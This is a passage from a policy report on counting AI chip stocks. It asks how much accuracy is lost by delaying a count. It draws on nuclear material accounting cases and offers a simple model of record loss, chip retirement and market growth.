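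Good records also make the physical measurement more precise. Wood and colleagues calculated that knowing one reactor's temperatures and fuel more exactly would cut the measurement error from about 6.5 to 2.6 per cent. Some of the Russian records that would help had been lost or destroyed by 2002.

### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa produced highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant from 1978 to 1989. After the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA had to check whether its declared stock was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) notes that safeguards agreements required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed".

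The inspectors first tried a balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the products + uranium-235 in the tails

The balance showed a discrepancy. The plant's staff had measured the valuable enriched uranium carefully but paid little attention to the tails. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1994) reports about 371,000 kilograms of tails containing 0.456 per cent uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kilograms of uranium-235. The usual margin of two standard errors is about 526 kilograms, which Cochran estimates is enough for about nine Hiroshima-type bombs. South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that margin.

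The balance was inconclusive, so an analyst working with the IAEA used the operating records to estimate how much the plant could have produced. In an interview in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, he said he gave his estimate before seeing South Africa's declared figure. He called the survival of 15 years of detailed records "extremely fortunate". He also said he would have had no chance without help from the plant's scientists and staff, who could explain its unusual chemical losses.

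By September 1993 the inspectors had examined many thousands of records and substantially reduced the discrepancy. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. Earlier that year South Africa had revealed that it once had nuclear bombs, and inspectors found that identification numbers on the remaining components matched the bombs' logbooks. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because staff regarded it as ordinary metal of little value. Chip owners may be equally careless with records of broken boards.

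This case is encouraging, but it depended on a cooperative government and on staff who still remembered the plant. The inspectors also started work less than two years after the plant closed.

### America's missing plutonium

The United States had an easier task in one respect, because it was auditing itself. In 1996 its Department of Energy published a history of American plutonium since 1944, using paper records from the early years and electronic data from the late 1960s onwards. The government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes. Even allowing for known uses and losses, it had 2.8 tonnes less than it should have had according to its records, a gap of 2.5 per cent of the total. That would be enough for nearly 400 warheads, using Wood and colleagues' figure for the plutonium in each.

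The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of that history, attributes the gap to causes such as plutonium stuck in equipment, poor measurements of waste, unmeasured spills and recording errors. About 68 per cent of the gap arose before the late 1960s, when measurements were less accurate. The department said it had investigated the differences for signs of theft.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) reports that by 2009, workers cleaning up two closed sites had recovered 0.4 tonnes of the missing plutonium, which reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes. The department traced another 0.8 tonnes to understated waste shipments in the 1950s and 1960s. Late reconstruction can therefore improve with time if the material stays where people left it.

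The amount of plutonium in old waste remains uncertain, though. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that waste held 9.7 tonnes in 2009, while the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* put the amount discarded by then at about 12.7 tonnes. The two figures may not cover exactly the same waste, but the gap between them is larger than the entire unaccounted difference. At the Hanford site, a 1974 waste estimate was 0.4 tonnes higher than the recorded losses. The department could not tell from the site's records whether someone had counted the same plutonium twice or whether the waste explained part of the unaccounted difference.

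### What AI chips leave behind

The table lists the main traces that might survive from a past stock of AI chips. Its lifetimes are rough judgments, because nobody seems to have tested how well these traces would support a late count.

| Trace | What it could bound | How long it may last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die markings and identifiers | Model and origin of each chip found; sometimes total production | As long as the silicon | Someone has to find the chip |
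| Vendor databases | Number sold, by model and first buyer | Years or decades, if the vendor keeps them | Later owners are often missing |
| Foundry output | Upper limit on chips made | Years for production files; indefinitely for published revenue | Yield and product mix are uncertain |
| Electricity and cooling records | Upper limit on chips running at one time | Probably a few years for detailed data, longer for bills | They don't identify the chips |
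| Building permits | Upper limit on a site's planned capacity | Often decades | Owners may build less, or build secretly |
| Archived satellite images | Opening date and upper limit on visible cooling | Decades, if an archive keeps them | Nobody can photograph the past |
| Published training runs | Lower limit on chips used together | Indefinitely, once widely copied | Developers may rent the chips or omit details |
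| Scrap | Lower limit on chips retired | Until someone shreds or melts it | Recyclers mix hardware from many owners |

Several of these traces, like the satellite estimate of Horinger's capacity, give only a maximum. Published training runs give a minimum. A developer that reports using 5 × 10^25 operations in 60 days must have had access to nearly 10,000 H100s, assuming each did 10^15 operations a second. The report wouldn't show other chips that the developer had in storage or was using for something else.

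Electricity meters are the closest equivalent to graphite because they add up use over many years. But they measure total energy use, not the number of chips. A 12-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s running at full power for four years uses about 420 gigawatt-hours, whether it keeps the same chips throughout or replaces them all after two years. In the second case the site has held 20,000 chips, and the meter readings don't show where the first 10,000 went.

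Identifiers can do more than identify single chips. If a maker numbers its chips in sequence from 1, inspectors can estimate total production from a random sample:

total ≈ highest number found + highest number found ÷ sample size − 1

Allied analysts used serial numbers in a similar way to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. If inspectors found 20 Ascend boards of one model and the highest serial number was 57,000, the best estimate would be about 60,000 boards. They could be 95 per cent confident that there were no more than about 66,000. The method could be valuable for Chinese chips because it doesn't require the maker's files. However, the maker could skip or scramble the numbers, and the boards inspectors find may not be a random sample. Even a correct total wouldn't show who had the other boards.

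No known trace in a data centre records the cumulative number of chips the way graphite in a reactor records neutrons. A foundry is a better counterpart to a reactor because it makes the chips. But its record of past output is mainly files, and no known physical mark in its machines shows how many AI chips they have made.

Chips are also much easier to move than a reactor. The graphite at Trawsfynydd still held evidence of plutonium production after the used fuel had gone. When a server is removed, the chips' markings and identifiers go with it. An inspector who arrives late may find the building, its power supply and its cooling towers, but those would look much the same whichever chips had been inside.

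### Why chips might still be easier

There is a good case that the nuclear comparison is too pessimistic, because digital records are plentiful and easy to copy. The H100 with serial number 40718823 might appear in Nvidia's shipping list, Delmar's build record and Pike Cloud's asset register, so losing one file would not necessarily erase its history. The IAEA's team had to work through thousands of records from a single plant, whereas software could compare millions of serial numbers in hours.

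Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they are discrete units. Much of America's 2.5 per cent gap came from material that was hard to measure, such as plutonium stuck in pipes. Missed chips also matter less over time, because chips usually wear out within years, whereas plutonium made in 1950 is still usable in weapons. For chips that Nvidia sold openly, a late count from complete shipping lists could well have a smaller percentage error than the American plutonium account. The error might need to be smaller, because 2.5 per cent of 20 million H100e is 500,000.

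The weak point of late reconstruction is its assumption that the files will survive unaltered. Inspectors can test an old paper record by examining its fibres, ink and signatures, but Fetter warned in 1993 that someone could alter computer files "easily and without detection". Published hashes help only if someone creates them before the files change. Copies help most if companies with different interests hold them, which is doubtful for chips made entirely in China.

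Files are also as easy to delete as to copy. A routine clear-out or a bankruptcy can remove millions of entries at once, and the staff who understood the database may have left. Inspectors who lose a reactor's logbooks can still drill into its graphite core and get a less precise answer. Without the shipping lists, chip inspectors would have to rely on power supplies, permits and satellite images, which can show how many chips a site had room for but not how many it had.

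## How much accuracy is lost by waiting

Lost files would damage some parts of a late count much more than others. World totals should lose little accuracy, because anyone can read Nvidia's old accounts years later. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 15 per cent below that figure to 18 per cent above it. Its estimate for the last quarter of 2024, almost two years more recent, was hardly more precise, with an interval from 15 per cent below to 17 per cent above.

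Estimates for single users are much less precise, even when they are recent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an interval of 1 million to 2.5 million H100e for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Published accounts can't narrow that range, so a later auditor would need Google's own files. Delay therefore mainly risks losing the evidence of who held each chip.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

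The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the stock grew at that rate, the chips that existed at the end of 2026 would account for only 6 per cent of the computing power of all chips sold by the end of 2029, and 1 per cent by the end of 2031.

Growth may slow before then. Epoch AI already sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The cost of sustaining growth is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. A dollar buys about 49 per cent more computing power each year, so 2.5-fold growth requires spending to rise by 68 per cent a year. At that pace, the roughly $1 trillion that companies are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 would become $13 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of today's world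 output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that the five largest cloud companies were already on course to spend more than their operations brought in.

If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the chips in stock at the end of 2026 would make up 30 per cent of the 2029 total. Growth that slow would require sales to fall from 30 million H100e in 2026, when the stock rose from 20 million to 50 million, to 25 million in 2027. Because chips keep getting cheaper, spending on them would fall by over 40 per cent. If spending stayed flat, the 2026 chips would be about 19 per cent of the 2029 total.

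### How long chips keep working

Estimates of a chip's life range from one year to more than eight. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues for one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought chips under typical AI workloads would wear out within three years.

Meta's training of Llama 3 provides better data. Over 54 days, faults in the processors interrupted it 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this into a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year. Permanent losses may have been lower, since some faults can be fixed, but chips may also fail more often as they age.

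The blogger Sean Goedecke collected evidence that AI chips last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs that are still fully used, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. These are companies' own claims, but they are hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum.

Owners may also scrap chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that an H100 becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Higher prices give owners a reason to keep old chips running.

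Depreciation schedules are a poor guide to how long chips actually last because they don't measure how many have failed. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* describes five-year schedules as becoming the norm for AI cloud companies, while the investor Michael Burry accuses big technology companies of stretching their schedules to inflate reported profits (Fortune (2025)).

AI chips stay in service after developers stop using them for the largest training runs. Across five modern designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last leading model trained on it. The H100 first shipped in late 2022, so it would be reaching that age now, but it could run trained models for years afterwards.

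### A simple model of delay

The model below compares a count at the end of 2026 with reconstructions at the end of 2029 and 2031. A count "misses" a working chip if inspectors can't establish who holds it. The results illustrate how the assumptions interact and are not forecasts.

Google, Amazon and Huawei keep many of their chips or sell them where outsiders can't see. They supplied about 29 per cent of the computing power shipped in late 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. The model rounds this to 30 per cent and assumes inspectors can't check a tenth of it, which is about Huawei's part.

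| Assumption | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 50 million H100e | Recent growth |
| Growth of total sales to date | 2.5-fold a year | Recent growth |
| Chips outside open sale | 30%, of which a tenth can't be checked | Shipments in late 2025 |
| Diverted chips | 3% | Median smuggling estimate |
| Records lost | 5% of the remaining usable records a year | A guess |
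| Chips retired | 10% a year | Failures at Meta, rounded up |

A count at the end of 2026 would miss the 3 per cent that inspectors can't check and the 3 per cent that smugglers have diverted, or 3 million H100e in all. Waiting adds the chips whose records have disappeared in the meantime:

extra chips missed = 2026 stock × share still working × share traceable in 2026 × share of records lost

For 2029, this is 50 million × 0.729 × 0.94 × 0.143, or 4.9 million H100e. The table covers only chips that existed at the end of 2026. Its fourth column assumes owners report what happens to those chips after the early count. All figures are rounded and in millions of H100e.

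| Date | Still working | Missed by a first count on that date | Missed if the 2026 count is kept up to date | Extra missed by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50.0 | 3.0 (6%) | 3.0 (6%) | 0 |
| End of 2029 | 36.5 | 7.1 (19%) | 2.2 (6%) | 4.9 |
| End of 2031 | 29.5 | 8.0 (27%) | 1.8 (6%) | 6.3 |

The extra 4.9 million equals 0.7 per cent of all chips working in 2029 if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and 3.3 per cent if it grows 1.5-fold. The extra 6.3 million for 2031 equals 0.1 per cent of all chips working that year at the faster growth rate and 2 per cent at the slower one.

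### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row changes one starting value and leaves the others alone. The figures are again in millions of H100e.

| Change | Missed by a count in 2026 | Extra missed by waiting until 2029 | Extra missed by waiting until 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Growth of 1.5-fold a year | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 50% of chips outside open sale | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
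| 8% of chips diverted | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 1% of records lost a year | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 15% of records lost a year | 3.0 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| 3% of chips retired a year | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| 30% of chips retired a year | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Smuggling makes any count less accurate, but it slightly reduces the accuracy lost by waiting, because inspectors could never have traced the smuggled chips anyway. Growth in the stock changes the loss as a share of the total but not the absolute number. The result depends most on how fast records disappear, which nobody has measured.

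Retention rules give a rough check on the 5 per cent guess. By the end of 2029, American exporters could lawfully have destroyed their records of chips sold up to the end of 2024, which make up about 14 per cent of the 2026 stock. The model's estimate of the loss by then is also about 14 per cent, but it may underestimate later losses. By the end of 2031, the five-year retention period would have ended for every chip in the 2026 stock. If no usable record survived anywhere, records would be missing for 28 million H100e, instead of the 6.3 million in the model. That extreme is unlikely, because companies probably keep many files longer than they must.

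A government could reduce the accuracy lost by waiting just by ordering companies to keep their files, without anyone having to agree on a count. The same table shows that if the order cut losses from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent, it would avoid about four-fifths of that lost accuracy.

### Whether an old baseline would still matter

The best argument against hurrying is that almost all the chips that will exist in 2029 haven't been made yet. A government with limited staff might do better to record new chips as factories ship them. *Article VI* of the draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related point. It would restrict sales of chipmaking machines more tightly than sales of chips, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing new ones.

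The next table compares the model's results for the two approaches. It covers all working chips, including those made after 2026, and gives the number missed in millions of H100e, with the share of the working stock in brackets. "Record" means a register of new chips that starts in 2027 and never loses an entry.

| Approach | 2029, 2.5-fold growth | 2029, 1.5-fold growth | 2031, 2.5-fold growth | 2031, 1.5-fold growth |
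|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late count only | 62 (8.5%) | 17 (11.7%) | 392 (8.6%) | 40 (12.4%) |
| Early count only | 58 (7.8%) | 12 (8.3%) | 386 (8.4%) | 34 (10.4%) |
| Record only | 49 (6.7%) | 14 (9.3%) | 281 (6.1%) | 26 (8.0%) |
| Early count and record | 44 (6.0%) | 9 (6.0%) | 275 (6.0%) | 19 (6.0%) |

If growth is fast, the objection is right about priorities, because by 2029 the record would prevent the loss of 13 million H100e and the early count only 5 million. By 2031 the record would prevent far more loss than the early count even if growth is slow. The early count does better only if growth slows sharply and an agreement comes within a few years.

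Even a small share can be a large reserve. The 4.9 million H100e that a late count would lose by 2029 is more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre in late 2026. Most of those chips would probably belong to honest owners with missing invoices. But if one government secretly gathered a tenth of them, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 12 days, assuming the chips worked together efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that this training run, once the largest known, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

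Better algorithms also let old chips do more. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the 2026 chips still working in 2029 could do about 20 times as much as the whole stock could in 2026. The gain could be larger, since Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though some of that drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

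Whether this answers the objection depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the danger is that anyone could build a model above a fixed level of ability, the old chips become more dangerous every year. If the concern is that a rival will pull ahead, a hidden reserve of less than 1 per cent of the world's computing power is unlikely to determine who leads.

### Whether chips are spreading out

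The case for haste also depends on the market becoming harder to follow. The number of important suppliers has risen somewhat. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, an earlier report on a possible American register, put Nvidia and AMD's combined share of the market for high-end AI chips at more than 95 per cent. In late 2025 the two companies supplied about 70 per cent of the computing power in Voronoi's figures. Some of the difference may arise because sales figures can leave out in-house chips. But most of the new supply comes from Google and Amazon, whose manufacturing partners keep records that American and allied governments could obtain.

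China's separate supply chain is the more serious problem, but it is growing from a small base. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year from an estimated 23 million H100e in 2026, Huawei's output at 1 per cent would be 1.4 million H100e in 2028. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese makers' total output through 2025.

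Buyers are becoming more concentrated. The five largest cloud companies have increased their share of the world's computing power since early 2024, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the performance in its dataset rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, at the expense of governments and universities. Users may concentrate even faster. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would be using about 80 per cent of the total within five years.

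Single sites are growing too. The record size for a site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to hold 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. Waiting could therefore make the holders of new chips easier to find.

Old chips could instead become more dispersed if large owners sell them to many small buyers. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit register of chips, expects most organisations that upgrade to resell their old hardware. There is little sign of widespread resale so far. Princeton CITP argued in late 2025 that rental prices didn't suggest strong demand for used chips, and Amazon says it is keeping its A100 servers. But rental prices have risen since then, which could attract buyers. An early count would be most useful for these chips because it would record them while they were still at large, known sites.

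### Whether later tools would make counting easier

Better technology could make a count in 2029 more accurate than one today. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate from IAPS, a think tank, that Nvidia could activate location checks in as little as six months. The checks would need 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If they found half of the working chips with missing paperwork, the accuracy lost by waiting until 2029 would fall from 4.9 million to about 2.4 million H100e.

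*Article V*, from If Anyone Builds It, also predicts that investigators would find large sites quickly, even without an earlier inventory. It describes sites above 100,000 H100e as hard to hide and says intelligence agencies could probably locate those with around 10,000. It treats detection at 1,000 as uncertain and predicts that the search would become quite difficult below 100. Late counts would therefore be least accurate for small, scattered holdings.

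Some later tools would work better with an early list. *Article V* estimates that engineers could fit secure controls to existing chips within one or two years, but only "if chips are already being tracked". Baker and colleagues describe network taps and power sensors that inspectors could attach to chips already in use, though many of these devices have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Inspectors would still need to know which buildings to visit to install them.

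### What an early count could make worse

Announcing a count might prompt owners to hide chips, especially if smaller holders had later deadlines. An order to keep records is less likely to do so. In the model, owners would have to hide about 13 per cent of the 2026 stock, or 6.7 million H100e, to cancel the benefit of an early count by 2029. But that comparison gives every missed chip equal weight, and a million chips hidden by a government could be more dangerous than 5 million whose owners have lost the invoices.

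An early count could also lock in a bad unit. Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. It counts as 3.4 H100e by TPP, but only about 2.5 by its speed on 8-bit numbers. Neither measure is a good guide to how well a chip runs AI agents, which also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

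Listing exact models and numbers would solve that problem, but the list would still lack any chips that the first definition left out. Makers may also design new chips to fall just outside the definition, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. A broad first list is safer. *OHGOOD* suggests that officials could drop old generations as they become less important, so the extra burden need not be permanent.
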